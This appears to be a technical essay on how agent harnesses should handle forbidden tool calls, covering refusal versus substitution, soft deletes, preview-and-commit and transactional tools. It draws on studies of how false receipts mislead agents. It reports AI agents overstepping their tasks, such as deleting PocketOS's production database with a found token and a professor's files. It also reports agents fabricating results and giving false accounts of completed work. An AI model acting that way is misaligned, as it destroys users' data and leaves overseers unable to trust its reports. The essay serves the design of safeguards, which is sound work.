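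### Access, time and extra attempts

Masking tokens and rewinding a draft require access to the model's probabilities, which an operator has when running an open model on its own computers. Companies that sell access to models over the internet don't provide probabilities for the whole vocabulary. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, Agent-C therefore has to resend the entire prompt each time it rejects a draft.

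Kamath and colleagues ran Qwen3 8B both ways to measure the effect of resending the prompt. On the airline jobs, resending increased the text the model read by 68% and more than doubled the text it wrote. It also lowered the share of completed jobs from 39.3% to 36.7% on the airline jobs and from 42.1% to 36.5% on the shop jobs. Even with full access to the model, Agent-C increased Qwen3 32B's average time per job from 333 seconds without protection to 480 seconds.

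MENTOR's token shield adds almost no delay, but developers have to adapt it to each model's tool-call format. If they get the format wrong, the shield may alter the wrong tokens and make the model produce unexpected text. Feedback doesn't require access to the model's tokens, because an ordinary hook can deny the payment and return a message with the limit. Each denial adds at least one turn, and more if the agent tries the same payment again.

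## The case for building the safer action into the tool

The office agent needs feedback about deletions only because its delete tool has a permanent mode that the agent may not use. The operator could remove that mode, make the tool hide a record for a fixed period before erasing it, whoever makes the call, and document this behavior in the tool's description. A call to `delete_customer(id=4471)` would then do what the agent requested, so the harness would not need to substitute another action or explain the change.

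Building the safer action into the tool also answers the complaint that a hook makes the tool's documentation wrong for the agent, because the same call now does the same thing for the agent and the manager. The protection also no longer depends on the harness detecting a dangerous call. A hook on the delete tool won't catch a deletion that the agent makes with a shell command, but a database service that delays every deletion will delay that one too. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted a company's live database with a shell command.

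### The PocketOS deletion

*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses and kept its production database with the hosting company Railway. PocketOS gave a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that held the database. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage. When PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent wrote, "you never asked me to delete anything".

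Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's own account. The agent found an access token on the user's computer and sent it with a request to Railway's API, which other programs use to control the service. The token gave access to everything in the account, far more than the task needed. Railway's servers treated the request like one from any deployment script. The command, `volumeDelete`, ran immediately and nobody could undo it, although anyone who deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

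Another customer had already lost data that month because of the same difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), antjanlaban describes trying to remove one of two conflicting volumes through the API and accidentally deleting the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that the API command was permanent and that the recovery window covered only the dashboard. The employee also said the documentation described the command as permanent, but that accurate description had not prevented the mistake.

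PocketOS got its data back two days after the deletion, according to Mallett. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the call wiped the backups, but Abdelwahab writes that it made them look unavailable in the dashboard and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

Railway then changed its API so that deletions take effect after 48 hours, as in the dashboard, and it now delays deleting the backups too. Railway's *Changelog #0288* of 1 May 2026 confirms the new window for volumes and gives the PocketOS deletion as the reason for it. With that window, PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion itself. It would still have gone offline, because a volume awaiting deletion stops working, but probably for much less than 30 hours.

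### Deletion with a waiting period

Railway's procedure now has four steps:

1. Someone deletes a volume that holds data, through any route. Railway queues it for deletion and emails a restoration link to the workspace's administrators.
2. For 48 hours, Railway keeps the data but freezes the volume. A support reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* explains that attaching the volume, browsing it and working with its files don't function normally during this time.
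3. If an administrator follows the link, Railway cancels the deletion and returns the volume to its original state.
4. If nobody does, Railway removes the volume permanently.

An agent that deletes the wrong volume therefore can't simply reattach it. A person has to find the email within two days, and could miss that deadline if the agent makes its mistake on a Friday evening.

The claim that nobody is deceived also requires the published behaviour to be correct. In August 2026, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* still described the command as one that "will permanently delete the volume", months after that had stopped being true. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reports deleting an unused volume and reading in the receipt that it was deleted, then finding it still in the list. The user tried several other ways to delete it and filed a fault report before learning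 that the volume was in its 48-hour window. They suggested the receipt should instead read "queued for deletion — retained for 48h", which they thought would have cleared up the confusion on the first attempt instead of the fifth.

Another customer did much the same, as alfer-svg (2026) explains in *Detached volume cannot be deleted*. Both users had received the kind of receipt that a silent substitution returns, although Railway's rule applied to everyone. Building the soft delete into the tool makes the requested action match the executed one, but somebody still has to rewrite the receipt.

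The reply to alfer-svg adds that nobody, including Railway's staff, can shorten the window. This is good protection against a hurried agent, but it inconveniences users who need the deletion to finish sooner. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, one user couldn't reinstall a program because the old volume still counted towards the account's storage limit.

Roboflow makes software for building image-recognition systems. According to its *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*, deleted items go to a trash folder for 30 days, whether the request comes from the dashboard, the API or the command line, but users can empty the trash at any time. An agent that is allowed to empty it can still delete items permanently, in two calls instead of one. Deleting a project also cancels any training jobs in progress, so restoring the project may not restore everything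 the deletion stopped.

A provider can also let the deletion go ahead but keep a copy. Snowflake's *Snowpark Container Services job service* announces that deleting certain storage volumes will first create snapshots, which Snowflake deletes later. The notice describes the behaviour before and after the change, so developers can adjust programs that rely on the old behaviour.

### William Baude's teaching files

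In November 2026, an agent that was supposed to renumber some pages deleted a year of constitutional law lecture notes and the current syllabus belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Tom's Hardware, in *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, identifies the agent as Claude and reports that Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, adds that the copies came from Dropbox's version history.

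PocketOS and Baude both got their data back, but in different ways. Railway's safeguard was part of its dashboard, and the agent did not go through the dashboard. Dropbox's history was part of the storage itself, so it covered the files however Claude had deleted them. Baude needed neither a hook nor a special delete tool for the agent, and nobody had to foresee that a page-numbering job might involve deletion.

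The recovery copies have to be stored where the agent can't delete them. Railway's old command deleted the listed backups as well as the volume. In an unverified case that Cross mentions, an agent deleted about 48,000 files and their local version history.

### Preview and commit

A waiting period suits deletion, where the data can sit unused for two days. It is less help with the office's migration, because the new columns are either in the live database or not. There the tool can split the job into two calls. The first returns a plan and a token, a code that identifies the plan, and the second carries the plan out:

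```
Call:     prepare_migration(database="customers", script="tidy_contacts")
Receipt:  Plan M-71: split 8,200 names, reformat 8,200 phone numbers.
          Nothing has changed. Valid for one hour.

Call:     commit_migration(token="M-71")
Receipt:  Plan M-71 complete. 8,200 rows changed.
```

When the tool issues the token, it stores the plan and a record of the database's state. The second call contains only the token, so the agent can't preview one script and run another. If somebody has added a customer in the meantime, the tool rejects the token and the agent has to request a new plan. Without this check, the manager might approve changes to 8,200 rows and get changes to 8,201.

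The first call does what a dry run does, but the agent asked for a plan and knows that a second call remains.

Even if preparing and committing a migration are separate calls, an agent can commit the plan a second after receiving it. The office would therefore have to let the agent prepare migrations but reserve the commit for the manager. It could handle the supplier's invoice the same way, with the agent preparing a payment of the full 5,000 euros and the manager committing it. This would avoid an unexplained 1,000-euro instalment that leaves 4,000 unpaid.

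Railway has a version of this called staged changes. As Abdelwahab describes it, a user's edits to a project collect in a list showing what will change, and the user can discard any of them before deploying the rest. No edit takes effect until it is deployed. Railway's own AI assistant stages destructive operations for review in the same way. When alfer-svg used it to remove the volume, the assistant staged the removal, and the user had to press Deploy, type the volume's name into a warning box and commit.

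Staged changes existed before April, but the PocketOS agent bypassed them by calling an older part of the API that deleted a volume in one step. A preview-and-commit process protects the data only if the API blocks every call that skips the preview.

### Holding effects back until the job is complete

The third design is for jobs in which each step is harmless but stopping partway does harm, as when the office agent cancels one phone contract and then can't sign another. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats a group of tool calls as a transaction, which either takes effect as a whole or, as far as possible, not at all.

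Their example is an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a rental car and then emails a confirmation. A small piece of code around each tool, called an adapter, labels the tool's effects by whether anyone can undo them. The transaction then goes through four stages:

1. **Execute.** Reservations run immediately, because the agent can cancel them later, perhaps for a fee. Changes that can wait, such as edits to local files, go into a buffer. The adapter holds the email and gives the agent a receipt that the message is queued.
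2. **Seal.** Once every call has returned, the program that coordinates the agents closes the transaction. An attempt to add anything after that aborts it.
3. **Check.** Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive.
4. **Settle.** If all is well, Atomix sends the email and treats the reservations as final. If the flight booking failed, it discards the email and cancels the reservations, starting with the latest.

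The third stage matters when several agents share the same data. Atomix gives each piece of work a number that marks its place in time. A sealed transaction T may commit only if:

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r ∈ R(T)

R(T) is the set of resources that transaction T has read or may change, and e(T) is the highest number attached to that work. The frontier of a resource r shows how far earlier work on r has finished. Suppose transaction 5 is cancelling a customer's order while transaction 7 is changing its delivery address. The order's frontier can't reach 7 until transaction 5 has finished, so transaction 7 waits. If transaction 5 cancels the order, Atomix aborts transaction 7, which was planned from outdated information, so that the agent can plan again.

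Unlike an edit automaton, Atomix doesn't have to make an action it holds back look complete, because the receipt lists the email as queued. The agent can therefore tell that it can't wait for the recipient's answer within the same transaction.

Mohammadi and colleagues also let the operator attach a check that examines the whole transaction before it settles. Such a check could add up four payments of 1,000 euros to the same supplier while Atomix was still holding them, whereas a check on each payment separately would let all four through.

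The researchers first tested how well agents recovered from faults. Agents running on GPT-4.1 attempted 30 customer-service jobs for a shop while the test software gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing. Some calls failed before doing anything, and others made their change but the confirmation was lost. With Atomix, agents completed 57% of the jobs without leaving stray effects. With six alternatives, they completed between 0% and 7%. With a seventh, which restores a saved checkpoint and replays the work from there, they completed 53%, or 16 jobs against 17 with Atomix, so recovery from faults is no reason to prefer Atomix over checkpoints.

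Email separated the two. In 500 trials, the job failed or the agent abandoned it, so the confirmation should never have gone out:

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Undoing completed steps after a failure | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix with email in the wrong class | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

In a matching set of successful jobs, every method sent all 500 emails it should have. Two older techniques also leaked nothing, but they needed 50 and 30 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

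The fourth row of the table is the main concern for operators. Atomix relies on whoever wrote the adapter to label email as irreversible, and it did worse than checkpoints when the label was wrong. It also can't guarantee that two irreversible effects happen together. If a job ends with a payment and an email, and the payment goes through but the email keeps failing, Atomix can only record what went out and what didn't.

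Because the adapters go in front of existing tools, an operator can add Atomix without the tool maker's help. But Atomix controls only the calls that pass through an adapter, so an agent with a shell and a stray access token, like the one at PocketOS, would bypass it.

### Tools and effects outside the operator's control

Most offices rent their software and can't change what its delete command does. Railway could redesign its API after April, but PocketOS could not have changed it beforehand. Akamai's *Delete a volume* warns that deleting a volume on its cloud service "cannot be undone". An operator who uses that service can write a tool that disconnects the volume and schedules its deletion for two days later, then give the agent that tool with an accurate description. This works as long as the agent has no credentials for the original command.

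Other effects cannot be undone by anyone. A tool can hold an email for as long as the operator likes, but nothing like the restoration link exists after delivery. A payment is similar once it has settled, and if the tool holds it for 48 hours, an invoice due today will be paid late.

A leaked secret is worse still, because a backup can't restore the owner's control over it. In October 2026 an attacker broke into Railway's systems. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), the attacker obtained and decrypted some customers' variables, the settings in which programs often keep passwords and keys, from up to about 100,000 workspaces. The owner of an exposed key has to replace it. So a publishing tool needs to check the data before it leaves, either by showing a preview or by refusing to publish.

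### Whether recoverable deletion encourages deletion

If a tool's description says that deleted data is recoverable for 48 hours, an agent may treat deletion as a low-risk experiment. Railway gives no figures on whether agents delete more often since the change, and the Atomix experiments didn't measure this either. The PocketOS case is little help, because deletion was still permanent when the agent deleted the volume. The agent later called the deletion irreversible in answer to Crane's question, but that doesn't show it had considered this beforehand. A direct test would give agents the same jobs with two versions of the delete tool's description, one saying deletion is permanent and the other saying it is recoverable, and count the unnecessary deletions.

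Even without that test, we can work out how much extra carelessness would cancel the benefit. Suppose agents make k times as many mistaken deletions when they know that deletion is recoverable, and people fail to notice a fraction q of the mistakes before the window closes. Permanent losses then change by a factor of k × q. If people miss one mistake in ten, agents would have to make more than ten times as many mistakes for the office to lose more data than under permanent deletion. But every mistaken deletion also takes something out of use until a person restores it, so an agent that made three times as many mistakes would cause three times as many outages, even if the office eventually recovered every file.

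## How a false belief about the last action affects later steps

When a safer action is silently substituted for the one the agent called, the agent is left with a record of an action that never happened. An accurate tool description avoids this by telling the agent what the tool actually does. The damage from a silent substitution depends on which later steps rely on the original action having happened and whether their results expose the mistake.

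### From a dry run to a duplicate customer

Suppose the receipt for the silent dry run reads "8,200 rows processed". The office agent then queries the new surname column and gets an error. It can work out what happened if it inspects the table, but it might instead assume that it mistyped the column name and try others. It might also repeat the migration, but the hook would turn that into another dry run with the same receipt. A persistent agent could add the column with a different command, which the rule also forbids.

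A search for a reformatted phone number can cause more lasting harm. When it finds no match, the agent may conclude that the caller is a new customer and create a second record. Later steps might then update one record and read the other, all without any call in the sequence failing.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar case without a hook. An agent said it could see a reservation page, although it hadn't taken the snapshot that would have shown the page. It then created two real Google Calendar events with flight numbers and a "confirmed" status.

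Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, gives a formal account of the underlying problem. Let h be a history in which the migration ran and h′ one in which only the dry run did. Γ(h) is what the agent can see of a history, and A(h) is the set of next steps that are safe after it. The agent faces "operational ambiguity" when:

Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅

In other words, the two histories look the same to the agent, but no next step is safe in both. A better model can guess more accurately which history it is in, but it can't be certain. The migration doesn't quite meet this definition, because inspecting the table is safe in both cases and shows which one occurred. The soft-deleted customer record comes closer, because a search finds nothing whether the record is hidden or erased. The agent therefore can't tell whether to confirm the erasure to the customer or ask someone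 to purge the data.

### True and false receipts in AppWorld

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm caused by a false receipt. The researchers used AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks by writing code that calls simulated apps. GPT-5.5 began each task, and the researchers stopped it after its first successful change to an app's data, such as saving a draft email. They then saved the agent's history and the database so they could restart the task from that point as often as they liked.

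They then made four versions of each state by varying whether the database contained the change and whether the receipt reported success or failure. The success receipt was the app's original response. The failure receipt was an error message saying that the operation "did not take effect; no application data was changed". GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from every version twice, which gave 1,040 runs across 65 kinds of task. The benchmark's checker then determined whether the whole task had succeeded.

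| | Receipt reports success | Receipt reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change is missing from the database | 28% | 45% |
| Change is in the database | 49% | 38% |

The top row most closely matches the office's dry run. When nothing had changed, a false success receipt lowered task success by 17 percentage points compared with an accurate failure receipt (95% confidence interval 10 to 25). When the change had happened, the same success receipt was true, and it raised task success by 10 points.

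The agents didn't always trust the false receipt. They sent the original request again in 53% of runs where the receipt reported success but the change was missing, compared with 10% where the change was present. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the request in 55% of runs after a false success and 91% after an accurate failure. GPT-5.5 repeated it about equally often in both cases, yet its success rate was 26 points lower after the false success. Failing to repeat the request therefore can't explain the whole drop in success rate.

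The 17-point gap measures the harm done by a false belief when the agent could still put things right. It doesn't directly estimate how much better refusal is than substitution. AppWorld had no rule against the missing change, so an agent that received a failure message could make it on a second try, whereas the office's harness would refuse the second attempt too.

A false failure receipt caused a different problem, which was duplicate changes. In 40 of the 65 kinds of task, the original change had added a row to the database. When the row was there but the receipt reported failure, Claude Sonnet 5 added an identical row in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after a true success receipt. The office would have the same problem if a hook sent 1,000 euros to the supplier but returned "Payment failed", because the agent might send another 1,000. An error message is therefore safer than a false success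 only if nothing ran. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies calls that take effect but return an error, and recommends checking whether the change exists before retrying.

The researchers later repeated the experiment with six more models. The table shows how much each model's success rate changed, in percentage points, when it received a success receipt instead of a failure receipt. An asterisk marks a result that could be due to chance.

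| Model | Change missing | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −26 | +13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −8 | +8* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | −44 | +16 |
| Grok 4.6 | −29 | +15 |
| GPT-5 | −10 | +5* |
| GPT-5 mini | −15 | +9 |
| GPT-4o | −42 | +18 |
| GPT-4o mini | +2* | +3* |

The effect of the receipt depended on the state of the database in seven of the eight models, or six by the stricter standard that Pakhomov and colleagues used for their main result. GPT-4o mini, which met neither standard, repeated the request in more than half of its runs in every version, so it may have made little use of the receipt. The table can't be used to rank the models by how easily they are misled, because Claude Sonnet 5, for example, completed so few tasks in any version that its success rate had less room to fall.

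The two receipts also differed in more than whether they were true, because only the failure receipt stated explicitly whether any data had changed. That difference may account for part of the effect. The researchers created every mismatch themselves, so the results don't show how often mismatches arise in ordinary use. Their planned analysis program couldn't run on the collected data, but two independent rewrites of it agreed, and replaying all 1,040 runs gave the same scores.

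### Partial answers and plain denials

Unlike a dry run, which changes nothing, a redacted file gives the agent some data to work with. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, come closest to comparing redacting a file with refusing access to it. They gave four models 30 tasks involving files, databases and a small web server, and made selected tool calls fail. In one kind of failure, the tool returned only part of the data without an error. In another, the operating system denied permission to read a file.

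| What the agent received | Correct answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | No answer, or a report that the data was unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, an agent received half of the rows in a file and reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars "across all rows". The true total was 48,750 dollars. The office agent would make the same error if it added up the salary file with the directors' rows missing.

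Partial data also led to many more correct answers than denials did, which supporters of substitution can cite in its favor. But some of those answers came from runs where the fault made no difference, because there was nothing to cut in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. The tasks also differed between the two rows of the table, so a further test kept the tasks and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Partial data still produced far more wrong answers than a denial did.

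Agents rarely questioned data that looked normal. When a tool returned partial or garbled results, they repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. Kaynar and colleagues added a second, stronger model to supervise the agent, along with code that compared the agent's answer with the tool results. This reduced wrong answers across all the faults from 17.3% to 10.8%. But the code recalculates totals from the rows the agent received, so it would accept the office agent's 400,000 euros.

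*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Agents invented a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on their instructions. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response indicated the failure. When it did, agents generally reported the failure honestly.

### Whether agents notice that nothing changed

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested how often agents recognise a bad result. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks, and one tool call in each run either failed with an error or returned a plausible but wrong value. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so some apparent detections of wrong values were probably false alarms. Telling agents to check every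 result didn't help.

The wrong values didn't clearly reduce how many tasks agents finished. But in these tests, the action had run correctly and only one receipt was false. Later calls returned accurate results, which gave the agent a chance to correct itself. After a silent dry run, the receipt is false and the change was also never made.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked at actions that had no effect. In one example, an agent has to send different passwords to two colleagues, Mike and Mark. After messaging Mike, it tries to open its chat with Mark, but the click fails and the screen still shows Mike's chat. The agent assumes the click worked and sends Mark's password to Mike.

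The researchers froze agents' histories at moments like this and asked different models for the next action. When the expected change hadn't happened, models acted as if it had, or made a similar error, in 20.5% to 56.4% of cases. The exact rates are a poor guide to current agents because the models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and the model that judged their actions agreed with human reviewers about three-quarters of the time. Still, the tested models could see in every case that the action had failed, while a silent substitution usually gives an agent less evidence.

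Research on small models suggests why agents overlook such evidence. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, collected 100 cases in which agents doing simulated household tasks had ignored something they had just observed. At several points in each history, the researchers added a yes-or-no question about the situation and compared the scores that the model gave to the two answers:

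- s(h, q) = ℓ_yes(h, q) − ℓ_no(h, q)
- β(h, q) = s(h, q) − s(∅, q)
- A(h, q) = y · β(h, q)

Here ℓ is the model's score for an answer to question q after history h. Subtracting the result for an empty history, ∅, removes any general tendency to answer yes or no. The value of y is +1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no, so A is positive when the history moves the model towards the truth. Suppose the question after the office's dry run is whether the customer table has a surname column, and the true answer is no. If the history has moved the model 3 points towards yes, A is −3.

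In the household tasks, A was close to zero before the agent acted. It became strongly negative as soon as the agent wrote its action, before any result arrived. The result then moved it slightly towards the truth, but it stayed negative. The researchers call this "belief inertia". When they added an accurate description of the situation to the history, A became positive and the agents completed more tasks.

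The 100 cases include only ones in which the agent ignored an observation, so they can't show how often this happens. But if larger models behave the same way, the office agent already expects the migration to have worked by the time it reads the receipt. A brief or vague notice of a substitution may not change that expectation.

To address this, the researchers have the agent predict the result of each action, compare the prediction with what it observes, and update a written summary of the situation. Success rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points when they instructed models to do this and 10.4 points when they trained models to do it. The method can work only if the observation differs from the prediction when something has gone wrong. The office agent might predict that the migration will process 8,200 rows, and the dry run's receipt would confirm that number, so the agent would not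 notice that the migration never ran.

Checking the actual outcome is more reliable when the agent can do so. Wang gave agents false reports of success or failure, with and without a way to check what had happened. The check reduced incorrect final claims by 35 percentage points for Qwen 3.7 Plus and 48 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't improve because it already worded its reports cautiously enough to avoid these errors.

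### What a truthful note can repair

Pakhomov and colleagues' second experiment tests something close to disclosed substitution. It used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by finding the right entry for each slot. The researchers took 319 frozen states in which an agent had entered a wrong value. They left the grid unchanged and gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 four versions of the history.

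| History | Correct entries at the end |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| With a note that contained no useful information | 51% |
| With a truthful note that named the mistake and the correct value | 66% |
| Falsified to show that the agent had already entered the correct value | 44% |

The percentages cover the next three unfinished slots, or two if only two remained, and usually include the slot with the wrong value. The uninformative note was the same length as the truthful one and appeared in the same place. It produced almost the same result as the unedited history, so the gain didn't come from merely adding a message.

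The falsified history resembles a silent substitution, since it records an action that never took place. It contains the correct value, which an agent could have copied into the grid, yet agents did worse than with the unedited history. They may have used the history to work out what remained and skipped the slot marked as finished. That can't fully explain the loss, because almost two-thirds of it was in the other slots.

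The effect depended on what the note contained. In separate runs, a note that marked the entry as wrong but gave no replacement produced no clear gain, while one that gave only the correct value raised the score by 12 points. For the office, this suggests that "A different action ran" would be a poor disclosure. "A soft delete ran, the data still exists, and an administrator must purge it" would be better because the agent could use it to decide what to do next. The harness can provide these details because it ran the action itself, whereas software that cleans up an agent's ordinary mistakes often doesn't have the right answer.

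One reason for caution is that the truthful note helped mainly with the slot it named. In the 47 states where that slot didn't count towards the score, one model did better with the note and the other did worse. The note also appeared as a user message, while the false claim appeared in the agent's own call, and models may pay more attention to users. Many runs reached the 24-step limit, especially those with the falsified history. This probably didn't create the difference, which was already slightly larger after six steps, when nearly all the runs were still going.

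A clear warning may still fail if the agent thinks it has to finish the task. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents that received a warning about a suspect result. Many mentioned the warning but gave a number anyway. A short instruction allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" reduced the rate of wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. If the harness tells the office agent that two salary rows are missing, the agent's instructions should also allow it to leave the total unfinished.

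### Calls that change by accident

Agents already use software that unintentionally changes their commands before running them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, studied shell commands, which pass through several programs before they run. Each program interprets the text and may alter it. For instance, one may remove the quotation marks from `console.log("test")`, so the code looks for a variable called `test` instead of printing the word.

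To detect such changes safely, the researchers sent recorded commands along the same route but replaced the final program with one that only reported what it received. Two different texts can have the same effect, so they used the receiving program's rules to decide whether the meaning had changed.

Researchers examined 47,828 shell calls that six developers' agents had made on Windows. About a quarter contained code, special characters or long text that could be altered before reaching the shell, and 10.0% of those were altered, or about 2.5% of all calls. For Claude Code's Bash tool, 12.0% of the at-risk calls were altered. The most common fault there merged pairs of backslashes, and in 80.7% of those cases the wrong action ran without any reported error. The problem was much rarer on Linux, where commands arrived unchanged if the harness passed them directly to the shell.

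Error messages could also mislead the agent. In 306 calls, the agent had written a valid command but received an error message that attributed the failure to the command's text. It eventually succeeded in 162 of those cases, using 3.9 times as many tokens as a clean request, and gave up or never retried in the other 144. The office agent would be in a similar position when its surname query failed, because the error would refer to the query and not to the earlier dry run.

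The researchers also built a set of tasks around the changes they had found. With these changes, agents used 2.4 times as many tokens per completed task as when the calls arrived intact, and 12.3 times as many in the worst setting. In one task, 13 models had to save work with a message that contained quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but only one of 39 runs saved the right message, and in 19 runs the agent wrongly confirmed that it had done so.

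People who investigate a failed run usually see the same history the agent saw, so they may blame the wrong part of the system. Yang and colleagues had two people label 102 failures using evidence of what each program received. The software between the agent and the final program had caused 56 of them. A language model that read only the agent's history blamed the agent in 97 cases.

Their remedy, INTACT, sends a command by a route that the faulty program doesn't interpret. For example, it might save the text in a file for the shell to read. If there is no safe route, INTACT blocks the call and reports to the agent what didn't run. The researchers replayed 173 failures that involved a changed call, and 137 succeeded once INTACT had repaired the route. None of 187 other failures did, which suggests that the repair fixed only the intended problem.

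These changes were faults, so we can't use their frequency to estimate how often a safety hook would cause trouble. A hook's author chooses the new action and can make sure that it is valid and that the receipt is accurate. INTACT's main repair would also be useless for a forbidden payment because it would deliver the full 5,000 euros, so only INTACT's second option, refusal, applies to the office.

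If the history doesn't show that a call was changed, an agent unaware of the change will look for the fault in its own work, and anyone who reviews the history later will look there too. An operator who uses substitution should therefore record the executed action beside the requested one.

One result also counts against relying on disclosure. When the researchers showed agents each call as sent and as received, the agents did no better than without it. They knew what had gone wrong but couldn't repair the route. The office agent would be in a similar position if it were told only that its payment had changed, but telling it who could approve the remaining 4,000 euros would give it a useful next step.

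### An experiment to compare the responses

A direct test comparing refusal with substitution is still missing, but researchers could run one using the frozen-state method. They would stop an agent just after it had written a forbidden call, then continue from that point three separate times, once with a refusal that states the rule, once with a silent substitution and once with a disclosed substitution. Both substitutions would run the same safer action.

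The rule would stay in force, so a repeated call would get the same treatment. Silent and disclosed substitution leave the world in the same state, so any difference between them would come from the receipt. Researchers could add uninformative text to the silent receipt to match the length of the disclosed one. Comparing disclosed substitution with refusal would show how much the safer action contributes when the agent knows about it.

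The researchers should measure how much of the permitted work the agent finishes, not whole-task success, because the rule prevents it from completing the task. They should also count how many later steps wrongly assume that the forbidden action happened, and check whether the agent leaves the remaining work open for someone else. The tasks would need to cover all five of the office's substitutes, since a missing column soon causes an error while an unpaid balance may not. Some tasks should have no later steps that depend on the forbidden action, because a false belief may do little harm there.

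The test would need about 370 independent runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 45% to 35%, and more if many runs shared the same tasks.

If disclosed substitution led to more finished work than refusal and no more false steps, operators would have good reason to use it. If silent substitution did as well as disclosed substitution, the false receipts in AppWorld would be a poor guide to the effects of safety hooks. If agents finished as much permitted work after a refusal, writing and maintaining substitutes would be hard to justify unless the safer action was valuable in itself, as a part payment might be to the supplier.

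## What the user is told was done

When the office agent finishes its jobs, the manager may read only its closing message. The agent writes that message from its history, so a false receipt can end up in the message as well as in the agent's later steps. Suppose the payment hook silently lowers the payment for Brandt's invoice to 1,000 euros. The history then holds the manager's request, the agent's call for 5,000 euros and the receipt "Transfer complete". From these the agent might write, "I've paid Brandt's invoice of 5,000 euros." It would be taking the amount from its call and the word "paid" from the receipt, since nothing in the history shows that the payment was only 1,000 euros.

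The agent's report is false, but it is sincere in that it matches everything in the agent's history. The error is hard to catch because checking the message against that history won't reveal it, and if the manager asks the agent whether it is sure, the agent may only reread the same receipt. A more honest model would do no better unless it also checked the bank account. The error can also spread, because the agent is instructed to email the supplier once the money is sent, and the manager may repeat the claim to an accountant.

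### An edited email in LangChain

An agent can give a false report even when a person openly changed its tool call. LangChain's review feature lets someone edit a tool call before it runs. In November 2025, two developers described the same fault with this feature on GitHub. One of them, hopegood, edited a tool's arguments, and the model then called the tool again with the original ones.

The other report, lesong36's *Agent re-attempts original tool call after HumanInTheLoopMiddleware edit decision*, includes a transcript. A user asked an agent running on GPT-5 nano to send an email with the subject "Test" and the text "Hello". LangChain paused the call, and the reviewer replaced the recipient, subject and text. The edited email went out, and the receipt confirmed it. The agent then wrote a second call with the original recipient, subject and text, which the reviewer had to reject.

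The transcript suggests why the model tried a second time. It lists the first email with the reviewer's values, as if the model had chosen them, and contains no sign that a person changed them. The user had asked for one email and the history contained a different one, so trying again looked like correcting a mistake. lesong36's edit included a message asking the agent to drop the original call, but that message is also missing from the transcript.

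zhangzhefang-github (2025), who proposed a repair, describes another symptom. The tool's receipt gives the new address, and the agent then tells the user that the email went to the old one. This is less dramatic than a second email but harder to stop. A repeated call goes back to the reviewer for approval, while a false sentence in the final answer goes straight to the user.

### Five proposed fixes

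The proposal grew over several days as each fix exposed another problem:

1. **Save the edit.** LangChain changed the call inside an existing message, and the change could disappear from the agent's saved history. The first fix built a new message containing the edited call and put it in place of the old one.
2. **Tell the model before the tool runs.** Even with the right call in its history, the model had no way to know that a person had edited it. The second fix added a note with this information.
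3. **Tell the model again afterwards.** The first note was too far from the point where the model wrote its answer, so the third fix added a reminder just before that.
4. **Use stronger wording.** Some models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, still tried to run the original call. The new reminder stated in capitals that the tool had already run and the task was complete. It also told the model to use the edited values in its answer.
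5. **Move the first note.** OpenAI's interface requires the result of a tool call to come directly after the call. The note from the second fix sat between them, and lesong36 got an error instead of an answer. The fifth fix moved the note into the model's own message, beside the call.

According to zhangzhefang-github, the models that kept repeating the call were trying to fulfil the user's original request to email the first recipient. All five fixes left that request unchanged in the history, so the notes had to override it.

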